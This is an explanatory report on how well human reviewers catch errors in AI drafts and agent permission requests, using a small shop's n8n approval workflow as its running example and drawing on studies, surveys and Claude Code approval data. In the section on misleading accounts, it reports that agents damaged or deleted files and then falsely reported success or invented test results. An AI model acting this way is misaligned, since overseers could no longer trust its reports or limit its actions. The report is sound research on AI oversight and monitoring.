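| The same, with the user's original instructions and a log of all earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

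In the invoice example, the fullest prompt includes the user's restriction, word for word, and an explanation that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. This isn't labeled a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the consequence with the restriction, but no longer has to find the relevant steps in a log.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. With the short description, they approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests, and with the instructions and the log, they approved 39. They approved 29 when the same facts were arranged around the consequence, but the arrangement may have had no effect. After adjustment, it was associated with 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with an interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Hossain and colleagues hadn't committed to their analysis before collecting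 the data, and they call it exploratory.

Reviewers with more information also refused more legitimate requests, though the change was much smaller. If the shop's agent made 1,000 requests, 50 of them wrong, a reviewer who performed like these volunteers and saw only the short description would let about 28 wrong actions through and refuse about 79 correct ones. With the fullest prompt, the reviewer would let about 12 wrong actions through and refuse about 135 correct ones, and each decision would take twice as long. These figures are rough because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, compared with 5% in this example.

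The statement of consequences didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such unsafe requests with the statement and seven of 30 with the log. The numbers are small, but Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain how data pass through several files.

The volunteers also saw only correct statements of an action's consequence, which a program would have to work out in a live system. In a separate test, the monitoring program that Hossain and colleagues built for this raised an alert for 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and was inconclusive on six. Nobody has yet tested how reviewers respond when a statement leaves out the problem.

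A clearer display can also give people false confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people who accepted a wrong answer from an agent often justified it by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, the display helped them find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the statement of consequences than with the log. Both experiments are small, and only one asked people to approve actions, so they don't settle whether clearer displays make people overconfident.

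Reviewers are poor judges of their own performance. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. The participants knew that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 faults that passed those checks (39%). When they missed one, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Beginners fixed 17% of the faults and advanced programmers 57%, but these groups had only six and seven people, respectively.

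Yan's participants also reported a strong sense of control in all three groups, including the group that let 60% of the excess actions go ahead. A shop owner therefore can't find out how well the review works by asking the reviewer.

### Approval rates from real use

Anthropic reported in a post that users of Claude Code, its agent for programmers, accepted 93% of permission prompts in real work. Its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

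Anthropic argues that such a high rate suggests many users click through by reflex. It also acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The share of requests that a reviewer refuses is

q × s + (1 − q) × f

where q is now the share of requested actions that are bad, and s and f are the catch rate and the false-alarm rate as before. An approval rate of 97% means that this sum is 3%, but one number can't determine three unknowns.

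Users can have a 97% approval rate whether they catch every dangerous action or miss most of them. Suppose they refuse 30 of 1,000 requests. If only one of the 1,000 is dangerous, they may have caught it and needlessly refused 29 others. If 100 are dangerous, they may have caught 14, refused 16 harmless ones, and let the other 86 dangerous actions go ahead.

A reviewer can approve almost every request and still catch most of the bad ones. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI model that decides whether OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, may act outside its restricted workspace. The model approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests but refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent went too far. These results don't measure how well people judge requests, and artificial cases may be easier to recognise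 than real ones. They do suggest that approving 97% of requests doesn't prove that people are careless.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. It takes this as a sign that users look at plans more closely. That may well be true, but people also have more reasons to reject a plan. A programmer may reject a safe plan because a different approach would be neater, while there is less to object to in a routine command.

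The published rates also cover only the prompts people still receive. Many users have told Claude Code to stop asking about certain commands, and The Decoder reports that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions.

Anthropic has other evidence that harmful actions get past people in real use. It looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure was 2.4% for flagged sessions where an automated check replaced the approval prompts. However, flagged sessions aren't typical, and a model graded the harm. The figures also exclude harmful actions that users refused, so they don't show what share of harmful actions people catch.

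Anthropic measured a catch rate by using a seeded error. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, a lower catch rate than any in the experiments on text. The automated check refused 937 of the same commands (89%).

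People may judge actions better in their own work than the testers did here. The testers were in an environment built for the study, so they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do damage. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to make the automated check the default, and it doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful.

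This result may still be more useful to the shop owner than the higher catch rates. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers only had to judge requests, half of which were bad. The testers had other work to finish and saw one bad command among many harmless ones, like an employee who approves an agent's requests between phone calls. That employee will probably catch more than 13.6% of the errors, because real customers are involved, but the owner shouldn't count on 60%.

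### A tool name and its parameters

n8n's *Human-in-the-loop for AI tool calls* suggests an approval message that includes the tool's name, as it appears on the builder's canvas, and its parameters, including the fields the AI model fills in. If the builder has named a tool that issues refunds "Update order", the reviewer sees that name in the message.

This message is closest to the second prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. People approved 43.3% of the unsafe requests when they saw that prompt. At that rate, about 22 of the 50 wrong actions in the shop's 1,000 requests would go ahead. If the message also included the customer's instructions and the earlier steps, about 16 would go ahead.

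A reviewer who sees only "Issue_Refund, order 4417, $86" would notice an absurd amount, but can't tell whether the customer wanted a refund or a replacement, whether order 4417 is hers, or whether the agent already refunded it. The builder could add the customer's email and the order record, including any earlier refunds. The record should come straight from the database, because the agent's own summary might repeat its mistake.

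The agent may also make the mistake in a step that needs no approval. If it looks up orders without asking and picks the wrong one of two customers with the same name, the reviewer sees a valid order number and a plausible amount.

A statement of consequences could combine these facts: "This refunds $86 to Ana Silva for order 4417. She asked for a replacement." Nobody seems to have tested such a message with n8n users, and in the experiment it was uncertain whether the statement worked better than a plain log. The evidence is stronger for including the customer's request and the earlier steps, so those are a better place to start for a builder with limited time.

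## Why do reviewers miss errors, and what happens as volume grows?

A reviewer who has the customer's request and the order record on the screen can still approve a wrong reply. People miss errors partly because a machine has already proposed an answer and partly because most of its answers are right. A long queue also leaves them less time to check each answer.

### An answer that is already on the screen

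*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of earlier experiments, explains automation bias largely as a matter of attention. People check a machine less closely when other tasks compete for their attention, and an employee who hasn't looked at the order record won't know that the delivery date in the AI's draft is wrong. The review found the bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it.

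The trial with physicians in Pakistan fits this account, since those who received some flawed ChatGPT suggestions did worse than those who received unaltered ones, despite their AI training. Bias doesn't explain all of the difference, though, because the unaltered suggestions may have raised the comparison group's score. The trial also had no untrained group and no group that worked without suggestions, so it doesn't show how the trained physicians would have done alone.

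### When wrong drafts are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool in cluttered pictures made of overlapping, see-through photographs. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this tendency to miss rare targets more often the low-prevalence effect.

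People seem to search less thoroughly when they expect to find nothing. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look at fewer objects in each picture and decide sooner that the target is absent. They also want more evidence before they say they have found something. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that this shift was large, but found no reliable change in people's underlying ability to tell targets from other objects. In most of the studies, rare targets appeared in 2% to 5% of the pictures, and in the shop's workflow 5% of drafts are wrong.

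The effect also appears in professional work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of an urban hospital over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during everyday work than in the single session. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also lists airport screeners and drivers as affected.

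Reviewers' chance of missing an error depends on how rare that kind of error is, as well as on how rare errors are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from an airport-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the banned items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time. The shop's reviewer may become good at noticing wrong delivery dates, because they come up every week, and still miss the one draft in a thousand that promises a customer free replacements for life.

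These numbers may not apply directly to a queue of emails. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Caruso and colleagues found that smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a sign of possible publication bias. They also couldn't get usable data for more than half of the comparisons that met their criteria.

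The shift was also larger in experiments that told people after every picture whether they had been right. A shop's reviewer seldom learns that an approved reply was wrong, so Caruso and colleagues' laboratory results may overstate the problem. Without feedback, the effect even reverses in some sorting tasks, and people stretch a category to cover borderline cases as it becomes rarer.

Deciding whether a draft is good enough is more like sorting than searching for a hidden tool. As drafts improve, the reviewer might start objecting to clumsy sentences that used to pass. Looking for one wrong date in a long message is closer to a search, so the usual effect is more likely there.

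### Does a better AI model let more errors through?

If the shop's owner switches to a more accurate model, fewer drafts will be wrong, and the reviewer may catch a smaller share of them. But customers are affected by the escape rate, q(1 − s), which also depends on how many drafts are wrong. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures had one, so 3.5% of all pictures contained a missed tool. When 1% of the pictures had a tool, people missed 30% of the tools, but only 0.3% of all pictures contained a missed tool.

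Signal detection theory allows a similar estimate for the shop. It assumes that a reviewer's impressions of how wrong drafts look are normally distributed, with the same spread for correct and wrong drafts but a higher average for wrong ones. A reviewer who catches 60% of wrong drafts and objects to 4% of correct ones has a sensitivity of about 2.0, meaning that the two averages are about two standard deviations apart.

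Suppose that sensitivity stays the same when the model improves, but the reviewer demands more evidence before objecting. If the reviewer adjusts to the new odds as well as possible, and a missed error and a needless objection cost what they did before, the threshold rises by

ln(new odds ÷ old odds) ÷ 2.0

standard deviations, where the odds are the number of correct drafts for each wrong one. At an error rate of 5% the odds are 19, and at 2% they are 49.

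| Error rate | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong drafts sent per 1,000 | Correct drafts stopped per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 4% | 20 | 38 |
| 2% | 41% | 1.3% | 12 | 13 |
| 1% | 28% | 0.5% | 7 | 5 |

The catch rate falls by more than half between the first row and the last, but the number of wrong replies falls by almost two thirds. An owner who measured only the catch rate would think the review had got much worse.

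The escape rate can still rise if the model improves only slightly and the reviewer relaxes a lot. If the error rate falls from 5% to 4%, more wrong replies go out when the reviewer catches fewer than half of them. This can't happen if the error rate falls below 2%, because there would then be fewer errors in total than the 20 per thousand that originally got through.

The number of wrong replies sent also depends on volume. If the owner likes the best model in the table so much that the shop goes from drafting 1,000 replies to 3,000, about 21 or 22 wrong ones go out, slightly more than with the old model.

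### Attention that drifts, and drafts that look finished

Psychologists have long studied vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. Their results don't transfer neatly to a review step, because the classic experiments used brief signals, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. Someone who looks away for a moment can miss a brief signal, whereas an email draft stays on the screen until the reviewer clicks.

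But a reviewer can look at a draft while thinking about something else. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and measured how often their minds wandered. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If that also applies to text, a rule that keeps each draft on the screen for a minute would not ensure that the reviewer spends that minute checking it.

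AI-written text may make this worse because it has few surface mistakes to alert an inattentive reviewer. A misspelt name or half-finished sentence in a hurried employee's reply can warn a colleague that the facts also need checking, but an AI model writes the wrong delivery date in the same polished prose as the right one. The physicians who checked AI-drafted replies missed about two thirds of the errors, and nearly all the physicians rated the drafts as trustworthy. That fits the explanation, but the experiment had no clumsily written drafts for comparison, so it can't show how much the polish contributed.

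An agent's account of its own work can be just as misleading. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of AI agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. Among the reports that recorded how the agent reacted to actual or demonstrated harm, the agent carried on as though nothing had gone wrong in 68% and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in another 11%. One agent erased a file and immediately reported that no problems had occurred.

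### The price of an objection

In the shop's workflow, approving takes one click. To correct a wrong date, the reviewer has to find the order, type the right date and save the change. If the reviewer declines the draft, somebody has to write another reply. A reviewer with a vague doubt therefore has to do extra work to find out whether it is justified.

Suppose the shop drafts 500 replies a day, of which 25 are wrong. A reviewer with a 60% catch rate and a 4% false-alarm rate objects to 15 wrong drafts and 19 correct ones. If each objection takes three minutes to deal with, the 34 objections take an hour and 42 minutes, which a reviewer who approved everything would have free.

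The experiment with emissions tables gives some evidence that this matters, since crowdworkers objected less when they had to supply the right number themselves. An employee whose manager counts processed drafts has a stronger reason not to object than a crowdworker who spends a few minutes on a task.

### Five hundred drafts a day

If it takes 90 seconds to read a draft and compare it with the order, 500 drafts take 12.5 hours, slightly more than two people can review in a day if each spends six hours on it. One person with six hours has 43 seconds per draft, or 31 seconds after setting aside time for the 34 objections.

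The reviewer could instead keep spending 90 seconds on each draft. Ignoring the time for objections, they would read 240 drafts a day, and the other 260 would join the queue. Extending the timeout from one day to one week would delay the first expirations, but after that about 260 drafts would still expire every day, and customers would wait longer for the ones the reviewer reads.

What happens next depends on the timeout setting:

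- With "Skip and continue", the 260 unread drafts go out, including 13 wrong ones. The reviewer reads 12 of the day's 25 wrong drafts and misses about five, so about 18 wrong replies reach customers.
- With "End run", only those five or so wrong replies go out, but 247 customers whose drafts were correct get no answer unless somebody steps in.

Reading every draft quickly may catch more errors than reading half of them carefully. With "Skip and continue", a reviewer who carefully reads 48% of the drafts and catches 60% of the errors in them stops about 29% of all errors. Rushing through all 500 drafts works better if the reviewer still catches more than 29% of the errors, which is less than half their normal catch rate. Time spent barely predicted accuracy in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, which suggests that some hurrying does little harm. But their crowdworkers chose their own pace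 and checked only one number at a time, so the finding is weak evidence about a reviewer who has 31 seconds for a whole email.

The calculation also assumes that drafts arrive evenly. If 200 arrive on Monday morning after a delivery problem, the queue is longest just when unusual questions make errors more likely.

### A company whose output doubled

The closest evidence on how review changes when AI increases the volume of work comes from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told the developers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each completed within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before it becomes part of the product.

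The company reached the target after ten months. The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Partly because there were also more developers, the total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many changes to review. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

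| Share of all changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| People approved it without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month but roughly doubled the number of silent approvals. The number of changes with no human review grew much faster than the percentage did. In the earlier period, about 11 of every 100 changes had no human review. With 3.1 times as many changes and 32% of them unreviewed, that becomes about 99 of every 310.

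The share of outputs that people review (u in the product u × s × a) clearly fell. The change in the catch rate is less clear, because a reviewer who approves an output without comment may still have read it carefully. The fall in u was not just the result of tired reviewers, but also of the company's decision late in the study to start sending changes through AI review and automatic approval.

The share of changes that undid an earlier one, which would rise if reviewers let more bad code through, declined slightly. Developers also didn't follow their AI-written changes with a bug fix more often than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects, production incidents and maintenance problems. The measures also can't show how many errors the remaining human reviewers caught, because the AI reviewers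 might have caught more as the people caught fewer.

A shop has less protection than this company. A developer can undo a bad change, but the shop can't take back an email that a customer has read. The company also had an AI reviewer on most changes, and the shop's workflow has none unless the owner adds one.

Reviewers did scrutinize AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared code changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review. After June 2025, the AI-labelled changes also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to completion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

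The same paper cites research showing that many AI-generated changes get no review. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, likewise found that most changes people made with an AI tool were closed without an explicit review. These findings are compatible, because reviewers can examine some AI-written changes closely and never open the others.

Volume may explain more of this than any special trust in AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects at 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes without traces of AI, and the rate for changes with such traces was lower by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. The review rate for "fleet operators",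 apparently people who run many AI agents at once, fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. This group already got less review than others in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written changes.

### When people stop reading

When people have to approve many requests in a row, they can check each one less carefully or stop checking altogether, which is known as approval fatigue. Zhong and colleagues judged that the user's handling of approvals contributed to the problem in 105 of their 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the user had approved a prompt that didn't make clear what the action would do. Some reports involved both.

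According to Zhong and colleagues, people who turn off approval prompts usually know it is risky, but they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of them in a session. One user of the programming tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Other prompts contain too little information for careful reading to help. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

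These counts can't show how dangerous it is to switch off approval prompts. People post about disasters but rarely about bad commands they refused, and nobody knows how many users ran agents without prompts and came to no harm. The prompts might not have helped much, given how many dangerous commands people approve in experiments.

In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% of the 107 programmers who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but said "I stopped caring" as the requests became familiar. Another said that, with three hours left before a deadline, they had the AI generate the code, tested whether it worked, and shipped it without reading it.

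More information doesn't necessarily help a tired reviewer. In the same survey, 42.1% said they sometimes skipped some or all of the agent's account of its reasoning because they were short of time, tired or had too much information. Yet 57.9% wanted lasting records of what the agent had done. A log can help someone investigate a mistake later, even if nobody has time to read it before approving the action.

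However, people's attention drops more for some requests than for others. In the survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected ones. These figures are self-reported, and the volunteers may care more about permissions than most users do. If they are roughly right, a tired reviewer in the shop is more likely to stop a strange refund request than a familiar-looking reply with the wrong date in it.

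## When is a review worth its cost, and when can it be dropped?

Programmers who look harder at a request to delete something than at a routine one are roughly judging whether a check is worth the time. It is worth it only if the error it might catch is likely enough or serious enough. Lijo turns this judgement into a calculation, with minutes as the unit.

### How long to check one draft

Lijo treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance that the reviewer finds it within V minutes is

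s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The curve rises quickly and then flattens. If κ is one minute, the reviewer finds 39% of the errors in 30 seconds, 63% in one minute and 86% in two.

An error that the reviewer finds costs R minutes to repair. One that escapes costs c minutes later, for whoever has to deal with the complaint. If a share q of the drafts are wrong, the average draft costs

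V + q × s(V) × R + q × (1 − s(V)) × c

minutes in total. Each error found saves c − R minutes. At the start of a check, the chance of finding an error is q/κ per minute, so a minute of checking saves q(c − R)/κ minutes. If that is less than one, even the first few seconds of checking cost more than they save. This is the case whenever the error rate is below

threshold = κ / (c − R)

Above the threshold, checking pays at first, but the return shrinks by the factor e^(−V/κ) as the easier finds run out. The reviewer should stop when one more minute saves exactly one minute, which happens at

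V = κ × ln(q / threshold)

Suppose the shop's reviewer needs one minute on average to find an error and two minutes to repair it, and that a wrong reply takes up an hour of staff time. Review then saves time only if more than 1/58 of drafts, or 1.7%, are wrong. If 5% are wrong, the best check takes about 64 seconds per draft and finds 66% of the errors. A reviewer with 500 drafts a day, who has 31 seconds for each, would find only 40%.

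Over 1,000 drafts, the 64-second checks take about 18 hours, the repairs take one hour, and the 17 wrong replies that still go out account for another 17 hours. The total is 36 hours, compared with 50 hours for the 50 wrong replies that would go out without review, so the review saves 14 hours. Lijo's formula leaves out false alarms. If the reviewer also objected to 4% of the correct drafts, at two minutes each, the saving would fall to a little under 13 hours.

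The result depends heavily on c. If a wrong reply loses the shop only 15 minutes, the threshold rises to 7.7%, and the shop should send its drafts unread even though one in 20 is wrong. If it loses the shop ten hours, perhaps because the reply promised a refund the shop has to honour, the threshold falls to 0.17% and the best check takes nearly three and a half minutes. Executives also seem to be more cautious when a mistake could do more harm. In the Zapier survey that Gillespie reports, 79% would let AI update a customer record without telling them first, but only 60% would let it approve a budget item under $1,000.

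The owner can also choose not to use AI for this work. To compare AI plus review with work done by hand, Lijo divides the minutes the AI saves per task by the extra errors it lets through per task. The result is the longest an error can take to fix before the AI stops saving time overall. He applies this to an experiment with consultants, on a task the researchers chose because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time, while those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time. The AI saved 6.8 minutes and added 0.139 errors per task, so it saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 49 minutes to fix.

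If a shop employee takes five minutes to write a reply and gets five in 1,000 wrong, switching to AI drafts with a 64-second review saves nearly four minutes per reply but lets through 12 more errors per 1,000. The switch saves time overall as long as each extra error creates less than about five hours of work.

### A better AI saves time, but may not prevent errors

The table shows what happens in the shop's example if the reviewer always checks for the best length of time.

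| Error rate | Best check | Catch rate | Wrong replies sent per 1,000 | Total cost per draft | Cost without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 105 seconds | 83% | 17 | 3.0 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| 5% | 64 seconds | 66% | 17 | 2.2 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| 2.5% | 22 seconds | 31% | 17 | 1.4 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 1% | None | 0% | 10 | 0.6 minutes | 0.6 minutes |

When the error rate falls from 10% to 2.5%, customers receive exactly as many wrong replies as before, because the reviewer checks each draft only until the chance that it is wrong and will slip through has fallen to the threshold. A better AI starts closer to that threshold, so the reviewer stops sooner. The improvement saves review time, but fewer wrong replies reach customers only when the AI is good enough to go unchecked.

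This differs from the earlier estimate from signal detection theory because that estimate assumed the reviewer kept examining each draft equally well, whereas Lijo's reviewer spends less time looking. If the shop's reviewer kept up the 64-second check after the error rate fell to 2.5%, only about nine wrong replies per thousand would go out. But the average draft would take up 1.6 minutes, more than if it were sent unread.

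At a given error rate, the owner can reduce the number of wrong replies by making checking faster. If finding errors took half a minute instead of a minute, the threshold and the number of wrong replies would both halve, and the total cost would fall.

By the same calculation, a reviewer who trusts the AI too much can look efficient. If they believe that 2.5% of the drafts are wrong when 5% are, they check each one for 22 seconds instead of 64, and 34 wrong replies per thousand go out instead of 17. This saves the reviewer 12 hours per thousand drafts, but the additional wrong replies lose the shop 17 hours, so it ends up five hours worse off. A reviewer who is too suspicious, believing that 10% are wrong, wastes less time, about three hours per thousand drafts.

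Reviewers can also check too little without being mistaken about anything. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses the same type of detection curve, but in its model the worker and the employer gain and lose different amounts from a task. A worker who loses little from an error may rationally skip a check that the employer would want. In the shop's example, suppose a wrong reply takes up 15 minutes of the reviewer's time and 45 minutes of colleagues' time. The reviewer's personal threshold for checking is then an error rate of 7.7%, so at 5% their best choice is to approve everything unread. They would start checking only if a wrong reply took up more than 22 minutes of their own time.

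Huang and colleagues prove that such switches can be abrupt, so that two workers with almost the same skill at checking behave quite differently. A better AI can leave the employer worse off, because it leads some workers to hand over a task and check too little. These are mathematical results about ideally rational workers, and they don't show how often real workers behave this way.

### How far the result holds

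Lijo assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that a repaired draft is correct, and that the reviewer knows the true error rate and minimises everyone's total time. The exact formulas also assume an exponential detection curve and a reviewer who reads for the planned time even after finding an error. The escape rate stays constant only under these last two assumptions. It drifted when Lijo tried other curve shapes. When the reviewer stopped at the first error, it rose slightly as the AI improved, from 0.60% with 30% of drafts wrong to 0.84% with 2% wrong. The conclusion about over-trust is more robust because it holds for a detection curve of any shape.

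The exponential curve has a more serious weakness. It implies that a patient reviewer eventually finds every error, but the crowdworkers who checked emissions tables missed most of the errors that broke the reporting rules, even though the rules were on their screens. Suppose the shop's reviewer can never recognise 30% of the errors, however long they look. The best escape rate is then the threshold plus 30% of the error rate. If the error rate fell from 5% to 2.5%, the share of wrong replies sent would fall from 3.2% to 2.5%. If the reviewer also speeds up, an owner who switches to a better AI can therefore expect somewhat fewer wrong replies, but not half as many.

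Lijo tested parts of the theory with AI reviewers instead of people. One AI model drafted short financial briefs, some with a planted wrong figure, and another checked them by looking up figures in company filings. Lijo told the reviewer to count each lookup as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost. Checking a whole brief took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so a full check saved time on average when more than 4.5% of the briefs were wrong.

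The reviewer checked more when Lijo gave it a higher error rate, but not gradually, as the formula predicts. In 96% of reviews it looked up either nothing or everything, and it switched somewhere between error rates of 2% and 5%. When Lijo told it that 3% of the briefs were wrong but the true rate was 30%, it made seven fewer lookups on average than when it was given the true rate, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. None did when it was given the true rate. Over-trust saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to the errors it missed.

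This supports the over-trust claim for one AI model, which was given the costs in writing. The experiment couldn't test the prediction that the escape rate stays constant, because a full check caught every planted error. Nobody has tested that prediction on people, who seldom know the error rate or the cost of a mistake.

### What a 99% approval rate can mean

An owner must know the error rate before comparing it with the threshold, and the approval rate is the easiest number to get. n8n advises builders to start with more review than they think they need and relax it later. When a reviewer approves 99% of a workflow's outputs, n8n calls this "a strong signal" that the step can run without approval, with occasional spot checks.

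The approval rate is made up of correct drafts that the reviewer passes and wrong drafts that the reviewer misses:

(1 − q)(1 − f) + q(1 − s)

Like the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts, 99% can come from very different workflows.

| | Error rate (q) | Catch rate (s) | False-alarm rate (f) | Wrong replies per 1,000, with review | Wrong replies per 1,000, without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
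| Good AI, perfect reviewer | 1% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 10 |
| Weaker AI, poor reviewer | 3% | 30% | 0.1% | 21 | 30 |
| Bad AI, reviewer who declines 1% at random | 10% | 1% | 1% | 99 | 100 |

In the top row, the error rate is below the shop's 1.7% threshold, so the owner should follow n8n's advice. In the middle row, 2.1% of all drafts go out wrong even with review, and 3% would without it. The bottom row would show 99% at any error rate.

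n8n's rule does contain some truth. A reviewer who declines ten drafts in 1,000 stops at most ten errors, which saves the shop at most 58 minutes each, or 35 seconds for every draft reviewed. If the reviewer spends longer than that per draft, the review in its present form costs more than it saves, in all three rows. But only in the top row is the remedy to drop it. In the other two, the owner needs a better check. And if an escaped error costs ten hours, the same 99% would justify up to six minutes per draft.

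The approval rate may also be too high because the owner counts only declined drafts and misses the errors that reviewers corrected before approving.

With the catch rate and the false-alarm rate in hand, the owner could work backwards to the error rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard correction, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for AI models that grade other models' work. For a review step it becomes

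q = (share of drafts the reviewer objects to − f) / (s − f)

With the middle row's values, an objection rate of 1% gives an error rate of 3%. The formula can also show that an assumption is wrong. A reviewer with a 4% false-alarm rate would object to about 4% of drafts even if every draft were flawless, so a 99% approval rate would mean the reviewer had become much less inclined to object.

The true fault rate can be much higher than the rate an AI checker flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a checker that caught roughly a fifth of the kinds of fault in agents that handle customers' transactions. If such a checker flags 10% of an agent's responses, the paper estimates that 29% to 56% of all the responses are faulty, though it offers this range only as an illustration. If the checker flags nothing, the true rate can't be estimated until people have checked some responses independently.

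From 2014, an algorithm in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get, and a clerk could accept or change each result. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics showed that clerks changed slightly fewer than one in 100 results. They mainly lacked time, but also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. In an official evaluation, 80% of the job centres said the system should change, and the state audit office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The government decided to scrap it by the end of 2019.

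Nobody published the share of people the algorithm put in the wrong group, so we don't know what share of its errors the clerks caught. The algorithm was also a scoring system, not a language model. But under n8n's rule, the clerks' clicks would have been a reason to drop their review, even though the job centres had little confidence in the results.

*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes giving an agent more freedom in a skill as people correct its work less often. It warns that a low correction rate can result from a reviewer no longer checking carefully. Its rules record both the correction rate and an explicit human authorisation.

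### How many clean audits are enough

n8n's guide also contains a better criterion, which is to skip review where the AI "has been validated extensively on this specific task". An owner can give "extensively" a number by having somebody audit a random sample of drafts.

Suppose the true error rate is exactly at the threshold. The chance that N randomly chosen drafts are all correct is (1 − threshold)^N. The owner needs N large enough to bring this below 5%, so that a clean run would be unlikely unless the error rate was lower. Lijo gives the answer as approximately

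N = 3 / threshold

For the shop, the exact number is 173 clean audits in a row, and for errors that each take up ten hours, it is about 1,800. A short run is weak evidence of a low error rate. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a proposal for controlling what agents may do, calculates that after ten clean approvals the true failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%.

The audit can distinguish cases that look the same in the approval rate. If 3% of the drafts are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 173 audited drafts is about one in 200. If 5% are wrong, the auditor will typically find an error within the first 20 or so, and the owner can then stop the audit and keep the review.

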